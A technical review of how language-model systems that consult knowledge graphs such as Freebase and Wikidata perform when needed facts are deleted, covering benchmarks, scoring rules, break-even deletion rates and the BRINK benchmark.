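# Language models that reason over knowledge graphs when the graph is incomplete or missing

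## Knowledge graphs, the systems that consult them, and how facts go missing

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a company and its city or a song and its singer. Two large public graphs, Freebase and Wikidata, grew out of collaborative editing and cover people, places, organisations, films and much else. Since about 2023, many researchers have connected such graphs to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A language model can answer many factual questions on its own, but its facts date from its training, it cannot reliably trace their sources, and it sometimes produces false statements as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. A person can read, correct and trace the facts in a graph. Researchers hope the model will handle the language and the reasoning while the graph supplies the facts.

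This works only if the graph contains the needed facts, and often it does not. When a fact is missing, a system may return nothing, search elsewhere in the graph, or answer from what the model learned in training. The last case is hard to spot from the answer alone, because it can look the same as one retrieved from the graph.

### One question, two facts

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Xu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generate-on-Graph*, use the question of which time zone Apple's headquarters is in. Two triples answer it:

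- (Apple, headquarters, Cupertino)
- (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time)

Apple is the topic entity, which is the entity that the question names and where a search of the graph begins. Each step along a triple is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. In general, the correct path runs from a topic entity e₀ through relations r₁, r₂, …, r_l to an answer e_l. The graph is complete for a question if it contains every triple (e_{i−1}, r_i, e_i) on that path, and incomplete otherwise.

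If we delete the second triple, a search from Apple still reaches Cupertino but stops one hop short. Nothing in the graph marks the missing triple, and Cupertino still has other links, such as those to California and neighbouring Palo Alto.

### What different systems do at the gap

One long-standing approach turns the question into a formal query and runs it on a database engine. *ChatKBQA* (Luo, E and colleagues, 2023) does this with open language models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on pairs of questions and queries. The model drafts the query without looking at the graph. For the Apple question, the draft would look roughly like (JOIN (R timezone) (JOIN (R headquarters) [Apple])), which, read from the inside out, starts at Apple, follows "headquarters", then follows "timezone". A matching step replaces the names in the draft with the most similar names in the graph, converts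 the result to SPARQL, a standard query language for graphs, and runs the first version that will execute. The drafts are fairly good, with about 63% matching the reference query exactly. For more than 91% of questions, the candidates included one with the right structure, ignoring names.

Without the Cupertino triple, even a correct query returns nothing, though the empty result at least makes the failure visible. Xu and colleagues point out that a model that writes queries can't detect the missing triple, because it doesn't access the graph while writing. Its training queries also came from a complete graph, where "time zone" corresponds to a single direct relation, so training doesn't encourage the model to learn the longer route through the region that contains the town.

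Other systems train a component to fetch promising paths and leave the answer to a language model that reads them. The best known is RoG, from Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs* (a different Luo). Its model first proposes relation paths as plans, such as "headquarters, then timezone", with no entities filled in. A search then starts at the topic entity and collects every chain of facts in the graph that fits a plan, and the model answers from those chains. As a formula, for a question q, a graph G and an answer a:

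P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

Here z runs over the possible plans. The first factor is the probability that the model reaches answer a from what plan z retrieves, and the second is the probability that it proposes z. Training uses the shortest paths between topic entities and known answers as examples of good plans. At test time RoG uses the three most probable plans, which can help when a fact is missing. The plan through "timezone" retrieves nothing from Cupertino, but another of the three may reach the answer through California if training has made that pattern probable and the graph records California's time zone.

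*GNN-RAG* (Mavromatis and Karypis, 2024) selects candidate answers before finding paths to them. A graph neural network, a model that computes over nodes and their links, scores every entity in the part of the graph around the question as a possible answer. The system then finds the shortest paths from the topic entity to the best candidates, puts them into words and passes them to the language model. Pacific Standard Time can still score well after the deletion if other links connect it to that part of the graph, but the language model will then read a different path, which may be less convincing.

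A third group of systems has the language model explore the graph as an agent, one step at a time. In *Think-on-Graph* (ToG), by Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), the model looks at the relations attached to the current entity, keeps the most relevant, looks at the entities they lead to, and prunes again. It keeps up to three paths at a time and follows them for up to three hops. After each hop, it judges whether it has enough to answer. If it still doesn't have enough at the depth limit, it answers from memory alone. Each question takes at most 22 calls to the model.

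Sun and colleagues present this as a remedy for missing facts. In their example, the question is which party holds the majority in the country where Canberra lies. The graph has no "majority party" relation, so a formal query fails. The agent finds that Anthony Albanese is Australia's prime minister, and the model answers by supplying his party from its own knowledge. Such cases seem to be a small minority. Xu and colleagues found that about 70% of ToG's correct answers came straight from the explored paths, and fewer than 10% combined a path with the model's own knowledge.

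Agents also fail when the graph contains the answer. *Plan-on-Graph* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which Taylor Swift song won an American Music Award. An explorer limited to three paths picks three songs that did not win, finds no such award, stops searching the graph and answers "Love Story", although the right answer, "Blank Space", is in the graph. The paper's system, PoG, splits the question into sub-objectives, records what it has found for each, varies the number of paths, and can go back to entities it passed over earlier. This fixes the Taylor Swift case, but if the Cupertino triple is deleted, going back helps only if another path leads to the answer. The two situations look much alike during the search, because in both the fact has not turned up yet. PoG may therefore spend many extra steps looking for a fact the graph does not contain.

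*StructGPT* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a small set of functions for reading structured data, including tables and databases as well as graphs. The model calls a function, receives the result as text, and repeats until it can write an answer. The functions return only what the data contain, so after the deletion the model sees Cupertino's remaining links and has to pick among them, stop, or guess.

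### Why real graphs have gaps

El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, attribute missing facts to the scale of the graphs, constant change in the world, and the long tail of relations that appear only rarely. Luo and colleagues, in the RoG paper, put Freebase at around 88 million entities, 20 thousand relations and 126 million triples. That is about 1.4 triples per entity, far too few to record everything true of the people, places and works it covers. Wikidata5m, a large extract from Wikidata, has about 4.6 million entities and 20.5 million triples, or roughly 4.5 per entity. These ratios show how sparse the graphs are on average, but measuring the share of true facts that is missing would require an independent list of true facts to compare against.

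Triples are also spread unevenly, with a few entities appearing in a huge number of them and most in hardly any. Every new marriage, election or office move makes some triple out of date and requires a new one, but the question-answering experiments run on a stored dump of Freebase, which does not reflect later changes.

An absent triple therefore carries little information. Some databases are complete by design, so if an airline's timetable lists no Sunday flight, there isn't one. This is called the closed-world assumption. A general knowledge graph needs the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple may be false or just unrecorded. Cupertino still has a time zone after the triple is removed. The gap is harder to interpret when a graph lists no spouse for a minor politician, who may be unmarried or may have a spouse nobody recorded. The query result is empty in both cases, so a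 system will invent some spouses if it fills every gap and miss some real ones if it fills none.

### The question sets and the scores

Most of the experiments on this problem use WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), with 4,737 questions, and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), with 34,689. Both are built on Freebase, and each question comes with a reference SPARQL query. Most WebQSP questions need a single hop. CWQ questions chain several conditions and need up to four hops. For example, one asks for the time zone of the nation that uses the Bahamian dollar.

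Neither set can show what happens when a fact is missing. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* that the builders kept only questions whose reference query returned an answer from the graph. ("RAG" is retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model looked-up material before it answers.) The graph is therefore complete for every question. Xu and colleagues observe that the model mostly has to match the question's wording to the names of relations and follow those relations to the answer.

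The effect on reported accuracy is easy to write down. If the graph covers a share c of the questions that people actually ask, then

overall accuracy = c · (accuracy when covered) + (1 − c) · (accuracy when not covered)

and the standard test measures only the first accuracy. With invented numbers, a system that scores 85% on covered questions and 40% on the others would get 71.5% overall at c = 0.7, and the published figure would still be 85%.

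The questions also tend to be about well-documented subjects. Xu and colleagues counted the neighbours of the topic entities in lightly thinned copies of Freebase and found a median of about 428 for WebQSP and 27 for CWQ. These entities are very well connected compared with the average of 1.4 triples per entity. They probably also appear often in language models' training data.

Three scores recur. Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the system's first answer is right. Exact match requires the output to agree strictly with the reference, and some authors use the two names interchangeably. F1 suits questions with several correct answers. If P is the set of answers that a system gives and A the correct set, precision is |P ∩ A| / |P|, recall is |P ∩ A| / |A|, and

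F1 = 2|P ∩ A| / (|P| + |A|)

averaged over all questions. Suppose a question has four correct answers and a system gives two, one of them right. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 1/3, while Hits@1 is a full point or nothing, depending on which answer came first.

In practice, papers apply these definitions loosely. Zhou and colleagues read the published code and found that RoG and GNN-RAG, which both report Hits@1, don't rank answers. They count a hit if a correct answer appears anywhere in the generated text. Scores also depend on whether alternative names for an answer are accepted. Sun and colleagues reported 57.1% for ToG with GPT-3.5 on CWQ, but Xu and colleagues got 47.2% when they reran the same system without accepting aliases. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. Comparisons within one paper, under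 one scoring rule, are more reliable.

The reference answers also come from Freebase, so a score measures agreement with Freebase. One question in the RoG paper is about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series, and the reference answer is Busch Stadium. ChatGPT answered Sportsman's Park, where the St. Louis Cardinals played in 1946. Luo and colleagues present this as a hallucination, but it looks more like a different reading of the question.

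### Memory as the other source

When the graph has no time zone for Cupertino, the language model has very likely learned it in training anyway. Researchers call such learned facts parametric knowledge; this report calls them memory. Memory can rival the graph as a source of answers. El Khatib and Difallah tested several models without a graph, prompting them to reason step by step, and GPT-5.5 scored 79.1% on WebQSP and 74.0% on CWQ. The same model scored 86.2% and 78.0% when it used ToG with the complete graph, which was guaranteed to contain the answers. The graph therefore added four points on CWQ, the harder set.

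Older and smaller models gain more from the graph. Luo and colleagues ran RoG, built on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, without its planning step, so that the model saw only the question. F1 fell from 70.8 to 49.7 on WebQSP and from 56.2 to 33.8 on CWQ. The model still achieved more than half of each original score without any facts from the graph, so the whole score can't be attributed to the graph. This doesn't show that memory produced the same share of the full system's answers, because a model may read a fact from a retrieved path that it also knew already.

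The score a model gets without a graph varies between papers. For GPT-3.5 with step-by-step prompting on WebQSP, Sun and colleagues reported 62.2%, while El Khatib and Difallah reported 76.0%. That gap is wider than many of the improvements reported for new methods, so whether a system appears to do better or worse than the model's memory alone depends on which score it is compared with.

To separate the two sources, researchers put the same questions to a system under three conditions. In the complete condition, the graph contains every triple on the correct path. In the incomplete condition, researchers delete each of those triples with a set probability, so "IKG-40%" means an incomplete graph with a 40% deletion rate. In the no-graph condition, the model has only its memory. Comparing the first two scores with the no-graph score shows how much a complete graph adds and whether an incomplete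 one still helps. In the incomplete condition, a correct answer about Cupertino could come from an indirect path through California or from the model's training, and Hits@1 counts both the same way.

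## Deleting the needed facts, and when a damaged graph does worse than none

To test a system on an incomplete graph, researchers need a graph with gaps in known places. Xu and colleagues made such graphs for WebQSP and CWQ from the reference query that comes with each question. For a deletion rate p, the procedure is:

1. Run the question's reference query on the full copy of Freebase.
2. Turn the results into a list of triples. These are the crucial triples, the ones on the correct path from the topic entity to the answer.
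3. Strike from the list any triple that ends in a plain value, such as a height or a piece of text.
4. For each triple still on the list, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and delete the triple if the number is no greater than p.
5. Delete every other relation between the same two entities.

The last step matters because Freebase often stores one fact several times, under different relation names and in both directions. For example, one question asks which nation has the Alta Verapaz Department and is in Central America. The answer follows from two links, one between the department and Guatemala and one between Guatemala and Central America. Removing both links meant deleting six triples, four for the first and two for the second. The graph still listed the department's type as "Guatemalan department", which hints at the answer.

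Xu and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from each set and made versions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% deletion. They discarded the few questions whose topic entity had no links left. At 40%, the average question lost 4.3 edges in CWQ and 13.9 in WebQSP. WebQSP has shorter paths, so its higher number probably comes from questions with many answers, each of which adds a triple. Luo and colleagues found that 12% of WebQSP questions and 4% of CWQ questions have ten or more answers.

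A path of L hops stays intact only if every one of its triples survives:

P(path intact) = (1 − p)^L

At p = 0.4, the chance that a path survives is 0.6 for one hop, 0.36 for two and about 0.22 for three. The two-hop question about Apple's time zone would keep its path in just over a third of draws. Questions with several answers can be more robust, because Hits@1 requires only one of them. If each of k answers depends on its own single triple, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − p^k, or 97% for four answers at the same deletion rate. A 40% deletion rate is therefore severe for a two-hop question with one answer but nearly harmless for a one-hop question with four.

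Luo and colleagues also found that about 41% of CWQ questions need one hop, 38% need two and 21% need three or more. If we treat the last group as three-hop questions and ignore multiple answers, about 68% of CWQ paths are still intact at 20% deletion, 43% at 40%, 24% at 60% and 10% at 80%.

### What happened to systems that only search

The scores below are Hits@1 percentages that Xu and colleagues published in 2024, with GPT-3.5 as the backbone model. They are now out of date, but later arguments about damaged graphs start from them.

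| Crucial triples deleted | ToG, CWQ | ToG, WebQSP | StructGPT, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 76.9 | 76.0 |
| 20% | 40.5 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| 40% | 37.9 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| 60% | 33.7 | 60.6 | 51.7 |
| 80% | 31.4 | 55.9 | 43.7 |
| No graph, plain prompt | 37.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| No graph, step-by-step prompt | 38.8 | 62.2 | 62.2 |

ChatKBQA, which writes a formal query and runs it, had the largest drop. At 40% deletion, its score fell from 76.5 to 39.3 on CWQ and from 78.1 to 49.5 on WebQSP, so it kept 51% and 63% of its original scores. The hop counts suggest that about 43% and 52% of the correct paths survive at that rate, so ChatKBQA did roughly as well as the surviving paths allowed. Questions with several answers probably explain some of the gap between the share of the score it kept and the share of paths that survived. RoG lost less, falling from 66.1 to 54.2 on CWQ and from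 88.6 to 78.2 on WebQSP.

StructGPT lost about eight points with each further 20% of deletion. ToG's score on CWQ fell much more slowly. At 80% deletion it kept two thirds of its original score, although only about a tenth of the correct paths were intact, so most of its right answers must have come from somewhere else. Some could have come from other paths through the graph, and others from the model's memory, because ToG should answer from memory when it reaches its depth limit without enough evidence.

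A rough calculation shows how well ToG did on the broken questions. Let s be the share of paths still intact, and suppose that ToG goes on answering 47.2% of those questions correctly. Its accuracy b on the rest then follows from

observed score = s · 47.2 + (1 − s) · b

For the four deletion rates, b is about 26, 31, 30 and 30. These values are probably a little high, because short paths survive more often and are presumably easier, and because some questions have several answers. So with a broken path ToG answered around 30% of questions correctly, while the same model with no graph scored 38.8. If the two scores are comparable, which they may not strictly be (as explained below), searching the damaged graph made the model miss questions it could already answer without it.

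One published case shows how that can happen. The question was where the Appalachian Mountains run, and the deleted triple placed them in North America. ToG found no path and replied that it needed more information, although it is designed to answer from the language model's memory in such cases. The model here, GPT-3.5, could almost certainly have named the continent without the graph.

Correct answers that draw partly on the model's memory are also rare. Sun and colleagues, who designed ToG, found that about 7% of its correct answers combined a path from the graph with the model's own knowledge, and about 20% came from memory alone. The 7% is in line with the figure of under 10% from Xu and colleagues.

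Irrelevant facts can do harm too. When Luo and colleagues gave RoG's answering model random paths instead of the planned ones, its F1 on WebQSP fell to 35.2, compared with 49.7 when it had no paths. On CWQ, random paths helped slightly, raising F1 from 33.8 to 37.6. But a search that stops one hop short tends to return facts about the right entity that don't answer the question, and those may well mislead a model more than random ones.

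### The break-even deletion rate

At some deletion rate, a system with a damaged graph scores the same as its backbone with none. A straight line between two measured points gives an estimate of that rate. If the score is S₁ at rate p₁ and S₂ at rate p₂, and the no-graph score N lies between them, then

p* = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) · (S₁ − N) / (S₁ − S₂)

This gives 20 + 20 × 1.7/2.6, or about 33%, for ToG on CWQ when compared with the step-by-step score of 38.8. It gives 20 + 20 × 4.5/7.7, or about 32%, for StructGPT on WebQSP when compared with the plain-prompt score of 63.3. On these figures, losing about a third of the crucial triples cancels the benefit of having a graph.

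The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Sun and colleagues also tried self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one, and GPT-3.5 then scored 45.4 on CWQ without a graph. With that baseline, ToG breaks even at about 5% deletion. With 1,000 questions, a score near 38% also has a sampling margin of error of about three points either way, so ToG's 37.9 at 40% deletion is indistinguishable from 38.8. Xu and colleagues conclude that both ToG and StructGPT did worse at 40% deletion than the model alone. For ToG on WebQSP, that conclusion depends on which of two printed scores is right, because their main comparison lists 63.4 and the full series lists 61.4.

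On CWQ, the no-graph baseline also appears to have been scored more leniently than ToG. The no-graph scores that Xu and colleagues list for GPT-3.5 match those in the 2023 ToG paper to the decimal, on both question sets and for all three ways of prompting, so they appear to be the same measurements. But Xu and colleagues counted alternative names for CWQ answers as wrong, which cut ToG's score from 57.1 to 47.2. If that rule had lowered the baseline by the same fraction, the baseline would have been about 32, and ToG would not have fallen to that level until nearly three quarters of the crucial triples were removed.

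Xu and colleagues also ran their own system, Generate-on-Graph (GoG), without the graph, and GPT-3.5 scored 38.8 on CWQ and 62.6 on WebQSP. These scores are evidence against so large a correction, but the comparison is only approximate because GoG takes several steps where the baseline uses a single prompt.

### How much did GPT-3.5 know?

Published no-graph scores disagree by much more than aliases can explain. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores below all come from step-by-step prompts, except the one from Xu and colleagues, which comes from running GoG without its graph.

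| Model | Source | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Sun and colleagues | 38.8 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Luo and colleagues | 48.9 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | El Khatib and Difallah | 54.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4 | Sun and colleagues | 46.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4 | Xu and colleagues | 55.6 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4 | El Khatib and Difallah | 55.5 | 76.4 |

A better model probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 62.2 and 76.0, because Luo and colleagues got 75.6 with the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered between July and September 2023, around the time of the original ToG experiments. Scoring probably accounts for part of the gap. Luo and colleagues count hits leniently, which favours a model that reasons at length, because it mentions more names than one that answers in a word. Step-by-step prompting raised ChatGPT's score on WebQSP from 66.8 to 75.6 in their tests but lowered it by a point in those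 of Sun and colleagues, as we would expect if only the first scoring method favours longer answers.

El Khatib and Difallah describe a stricter rule, which requires the predicted entity to match one of the reference answers, so the same explanation may not apply to their 76.0. The prompts also differ, since Sun and colleagues showed the model six worked examples and Luo and colleagues showed it none. OpenAI also released several versions under the name GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the 2026 experiments may have used a later one. Running the old and new set-ups side by side would settle the question with little effort, but nobody seems to have done so.

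How much ToG helps GPT-3.5, if at all, depends on which no-graph baseline is used. On WebQSP, ToG with a complete graph beats a baseline of 62.2 by nearly 15 points and falls to that baseline's level at around 40% deletion. It beats a baseline of 76.0 by less than a point and loses that lead at about 3% deletion. On CWQ, the newer baseline of 54.1 is higher than ToG's score with a complete graph. However, these comparisons mix two laboratories' prompts and scoring, because El Khatib and Difallah took ToG's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores from the 2024 paper and ran only the no-graph prompts themselves.

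The comparison is firmer for GPT-4, because Xu and colleagues tested it both with a damaged graph and without one. At 40% deletion, ToG with GPT-4 scored 56.1 on CWQ and 71.8 on WebQSP. Without a graph, GPT-4 scored 55.6 and 75.7 inside GoG, and the 2026 scores agree with these to within a point. The damaged graph therefore made almost no difference on CWQ and lowered the WebQSP score by about four points. With the complete graph, ToG scored 71.0 and 80.3. If its scores fall linearly as facts are deleted, ToG would do no better than GPT-4 without a graph once about 41% of the facts are deleted on CWQ and 22% on WebQSP.

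### The 2026 retest

In September 2026, El Khatib and Difallah ran ToG with two much newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They themselves ran the tests both with and without the graph, which removes the worst of the comparability problem.

| Backbone and questions | No graph | ToG, 40% deleted | ToG, complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 74.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 78.6 | 86.2 |
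| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 68.2 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 78.6 | 85.8 |

With 40% of its crucial triples missing, the graph gave GPT-5.5 no measurable benefit on either set. Opus 4.8 may have done slightly worse on WebQSP with that graph than with none, though the two-point difference is within the margin of error for 1,000 questions. On CWQ, Opus kept 5.4 of the 9.8 points that the complete graph added. If we again assume a linear decline, the break-even deletion rates are about 41% for GPT-5.5 on CWQ, 37% for GPT-5.5 on WebQSP, and 28% for Opus on WebQSP. The rate for Opus on CWQ is above 40%, outside the measured range.

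These rates are close to the one third that the old GPT-3.5 scores gave, but the benefit that can be lost is smaller. Sun and colleagues reported that ToG added 18 points to GPT-3.5's score on CWQ with the complete graph. For GPT-5.5 the whole benefit is four points, which has to be enough to justify a search that takes many model calls per question.

WebQSP may now be of little use for measuring what models remember. In the 2026 paper, the no-graph score on WebQSP rises only from 76.0 for GPT-3.5 to 80.7 for Opus 4.8. The scores on CWQ vary much more: 48.0 for Qwen3-32B, 54.1 for GPT-3.5, 55.5 for GPT-4, 57.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 62.8 for Opus and 74.0 for GPT-5.5. Some of the remaining errors on WebQSP probably involve ambiguous questions or answers that have changed since Freebase recorded them. A complete graph can raise the score on such questions by giving the model Freebase's answer,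 even if the model already knew the fact.

Both question sets have also been public for years, so their answers may be in the models' training data. El Khatib and Difallah note that a no-graph score cannot show whether a model memorised the answers. If models did memorise some of them, the no-graph scores overstate how well they would answer new questions, and the break-even rates here are too low.

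### A small model that searches badly

ToG lowered a small model's accuracy in three of four comparisons in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026), even though smaller models know less and so should gain more from a graph. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, tested on 300 questions per dataset and deletion rate. Without retrieval, it scored 13.0% exact match on CWQ and 39.7% on WebQSP. With ToG, it scored 14.7% on CWQ at 20% deletion and 10.7% at 40%. On WebQSP, it scored 20.3% at 20% deletion and 20.7% at 40%.

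The CWQ differences are within the sampling error for 300 questions. On WebQSP, though, ToG halved the model's score, and doubling the deletion rate made no difference, so the missing triples are unlikely to be the cause. More likely, the model is poor at the search itself, in which it must choose among relations, prune entities and judge at every hop whether it has enough information to answer. Running ToG on the complete graph would distinguish between the two explanations.

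The same model can benefit from a damaged graph under a different procedure. With GoG, it reached 39.3% on CWQ at 40% deletion. Retrieved text can also do harm. When Kang and colleagues gave the model passages from an ordinary text search of Wikipedia, it scored 7.7% on CWQ and 33.7% on WebQSP, below its scores with no help.

### Gentler damage, and systems that still gain

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results for damaged graphs in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, an earlier paper from the group that wrote *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* They tested RoG, ToG with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and G-Retriever, which selects a small part of the graph related to the question and passes it to the model as numerical vectors.

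They damaged the graph in two ways. One was to delete 5%, 10% or 20% of all triples at random. The other was to find the shortest paths between topic and answer entities, pick one path at random and delete one triple from it. The table reports Hits, which gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the output.

| System and questions | Complete graph | 20% of all triples deleted | One path broken | No retrieval |
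|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 86.6 | 84.2 | 78.1 | 65.1 |
| RoG, CWQ | 61.8 | 58.1 | 57.4 | 40.1 |
| ToG, WebQSP | 67.4 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 57.2 |
| ToG, CWQ | 51.8 | 49.2 | 47.3 | 37.4 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 71.5 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 47.2 |
| G-Retriever, CWQ | 41.5 | 40.0 | 39.7 | 17.6 |

Every system scored higher with retrieval than without it in every condition. With one path broken, ToG still kept more than half of its gain from the complete graph on WebQSP and about two thirds on CWQ. Zhou and colleagues conclude that incomplete graphs are still worth consulting, which seems to contradict the 2024 finding.

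Much of the difference comes from how triples are deleted. With independent deletion at 20%, each needed triple is as likely to be deleted as in the protocol of Xu and colleagues, but its duplicates remain unless they are also deleted by chance. For example, four triples joined Guatemala to the Alta Verapaz Department. Independent deletion at 20% removes all four with probability 0.2⁴, or less than 0.2%, while the earlier protocol removes the whole link at least 20% of the time. Breaking a path also does limited damage, because it removes a single triple and leaves any other route to the answer intact.

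The no-retrieval scores also make RoG and G-Retriever look better than they are. Both were trained to read material from a graph, and a model trained this way may do badly when that material is absent. Without retrieval, G-Retriever scores 17.6 on CWQ, well below the 34.6 that Luo and colleagues measured for an ordinary seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Against that baseline, G-Retriever with a broken path is about 5 points ahead instead of 22. ToG needs no training, so its comparison avoids this problem. Its no-retrieval scores are also close to the 57.4 and 39.1 that Sun and colleagues found for the same Llama model.

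The systems recovered poorly even from this mild damage. After Zhou and colleagues deleted the triple giving Justin Bieber's nationality as Canadian, all three systems failed to name the country he was born in, although the graph still led from Bieber to his birthplace, London in Ontario, and from there to Canada. RoG answered with the city and G-Retriever with the province. The language models had very likely also learned the country in training. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of their other deletions may leave no route to the answer.

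### How the backbone changes the result

The effect of a damaged graph is the difference between two groups of questions:

change in score = P(wrong alone, right with the graph) − P(right alone, wrong with the graph)

When the backbone knows more, fewer questions fall into the first group and more could fall into the second. The ToG results on CWQ fit this fairly well. Llama 2 scored 37.4 alone and gained ten points from a graph with one path broken. At 40% deletion, Opus 4.8 gained 5.4 points over its score of 62.8 alone, and GPT-5.5 gained nothing over its 74.0. The graph was less damaged in the Llama 2 test, so the size of the trend is uncertain.

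How much a graph helps depends on how well the model searches it, as well as on what the model already knows. Qwen2.5-7B got 87% of the CWQ questions wrong on its own, so a graph could have helped it a lot, but it searched too badly to use one. Among larger models, Xu and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B beat Qwen1.5-72B on CWQ by 54.0 to 47.0 without a graph, but lost to it with a complete one. A model that scores well without a graph therefore may not search one well, and two models with similar knowledge can benefit quite differently from the same damaged graph.

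Someone deciding whether to connect a model to an incomplete graph can best judge by comparing the model's scores with and without it, on the same questions and under the same scoring rule. It is hard for a graph to improve answers about famous entities, because the model already knows so much about them. A model alone can answer few questions about records that no model saw in training, such as a company's internal ones, so a bad search has few correct answers to spoil, and even a graph with many gaps may be worth consulting.

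## The BRINK benchmark, which removes a fact but leaves evidence for it

If a system scores lower after random deletion, it may have failed to reason from the remaining facts, or those facts may not have contained the answer at all. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to earlier tests, including their own group's broken-path test. To avoid the problem, they designed BRINK (Benchmark for Reasoning under Incomplete Knowledge), which appeared in March 2026. They deleted a fact only if a general pattern in the graph implied it, and they kept the facts that pattern relies on.

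### Finding facts that the graph implies

The patterns are rules such as this one:

hasParent(X, Z) ∧ hasChild(Z, Y) ⇒ hasBrother(X, Y)

In words, if Z is a parent of X and Y is a child of Z, then Y is probably X's brother. The conditions on the left are the rule's body, and the conclusion on the right is its head. The program AMIE3 finds such rules by starting with only the head and adding conditions one at a time. Adding a condition never increases the number of known facts a rule explains, so once a rule explains too few, the program can skip all its longer versions. According to *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024), this makes the search faster.

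AMIE3 judges a rule by three numbers:

- Support is the number of facts that the body predicts and the graph records.
- Head coverage is support divided by the number of all recorded facts with the head's relation.
- Confidence is support divided by the number of all facts that the body predicts.

Suppose a graph records 500 brother facts. The rule above predicts 1,000, and 400 of those are in the graph. Support is then 400, head coverage is 400/500 = 0.8, and confidence is 400/1,000 = 0.4. *Neural, Symbolic and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) points out that head coverage is similar to recall and confidence to precision.

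Some of the 600 unconfirmed predictions point to sisters, but others may point to real brothers whom nobody recorded. AMIE3 therefore also calculates a more generous figure, called PCA confidence after the "partial completeness assumption" behind it. This figure leaves out predictions about any person for whom the graph records no brother. If 400 of the 600 are about such people, 200 unconfirmed predictions remain alongside the 400 confirmed ones, so PCA confidence is 400/600, or 0.67.

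Zhou and colleagues kept rules with a confidence of at least 0.3, a PCA confidence of at least 0.4 and a head coverage of at least 0.1. They call these high-confidence rules, although a rule can qualify with only three in ten of its predictions in the graph.

### From a rule to a question

With the rules in hand, they built the questions as follows:

1. For each rule, pick up to 30 cases in which the graph contains both the body and the head.
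2. Delete the head triple in each case. Keep every body triple, including those that other selected cases need.
3. Have GPT-4 write a question about the deleted triple, with one of its two entities, chosen at random, as the topic entity and the other as the answer.
4. Drop some of the questions whose answer is a very common entity.
5. Look up all the correct answers in the complete graph. The one that has lost its triple is the "hard answer".

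In the complete graph, the triple (Justin Bieber, hasBrother, Jaxon Bieber) directly answers the question "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?" The graph also contains (Justin Bieber, hasParent, Jeremy Bieber) and (Jeremy Bieber, hasChild, Jaxon Bieber). After the first triple is removed, a system can still get from Justin to Jaxon through Jeremy.

The same path also leads to Jazmyn, Justin's sister, and back to Justin himself. In a family with just these three children, the rule, taken literally, predicts nine pairs of brothers. Four are correct: Jaxon is Justin's brother, Justin is Jaxon's, and both are Jazmyn's. The rule's confidence is therefore 4/9, or 0.44, which is above the threshold. So the surviving triples narrow the answer to three candidates, and the system needs other information, such as each child's sex, to identify Jaxon.

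### Three graphs

BRINK covers three graphs of very different sizes. Family is a synthetic graph of relatives such as fathers, aunts and uncles. FB15k-237 is a small extract from Freebase, with 14,541 entities and 237 relations. Wikidata5m is a large extract from Wikidata, with 822 relations.

| Graph | Triples | Deleted | Share deleted | Rules | Questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
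| Family | 17,615 | 1,830 | 10.4% | 145 | 2,165 | 198 |
| FB15k-237 | 204,087 | 5,904 | 2.9% | 1,066 | 5,449 | 540 |
| Wikidata5m | 20,510,107 | 32,101 | 0.16% | 235 | 34,651 | 3,465 |

BRINK deletes a much smaller share of triples than the 20% to 80% removed in the earlier tests, but each deletion removes a fact that a question asks for. The number of deletions from Wikidata5m doesn't fit the published procedure. With 235 rules and at most 30 cases per rule, the limit should be 7,050 triples, but more than 32,000 are gone. The builders presumably raised the limit for this graph, the largest one.

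### What counts as a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues first compared how earlier papers had scored their systems. The RoG, GNN-RAG and G-Retriever papers report a "Hits@1" that involves no ranking. The ToG and PoG papers don't define their measures and cite earlier work instead. "Accuracy" can mean an exact match in one paper and a partial match in another. Under partial matching, the output "not Barack Obama" counts as correct when the answer is Barack Obama. Authors often copy scores from one another's papers into a single table, so a gap between two systems may come entirely from differences in scoring.

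BRINK's own scoring turns the output into a set of separate answers and compares it with the full set of correct ones. Besides precision, recall and F1, it uses three measures. Hits@Any is the share of questions for which at least one answer is right. Hits@Hard is the share for which the system gives the hard answer. The Hard Hits Rate, or HHR, is the ratio of the two:

HHR = Hits@Hard / Hits@Any

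Hits@Any can hide most of the drop in performance from removing a fact, because many questions have several answers and the graph may still state the others. One Family question asks for the four brothers of person 139, and BRINK treats one of them as the hard answer. A system that looks up any of the other brothers still in the graph gets full credit under Hits@Any without inferring anything.

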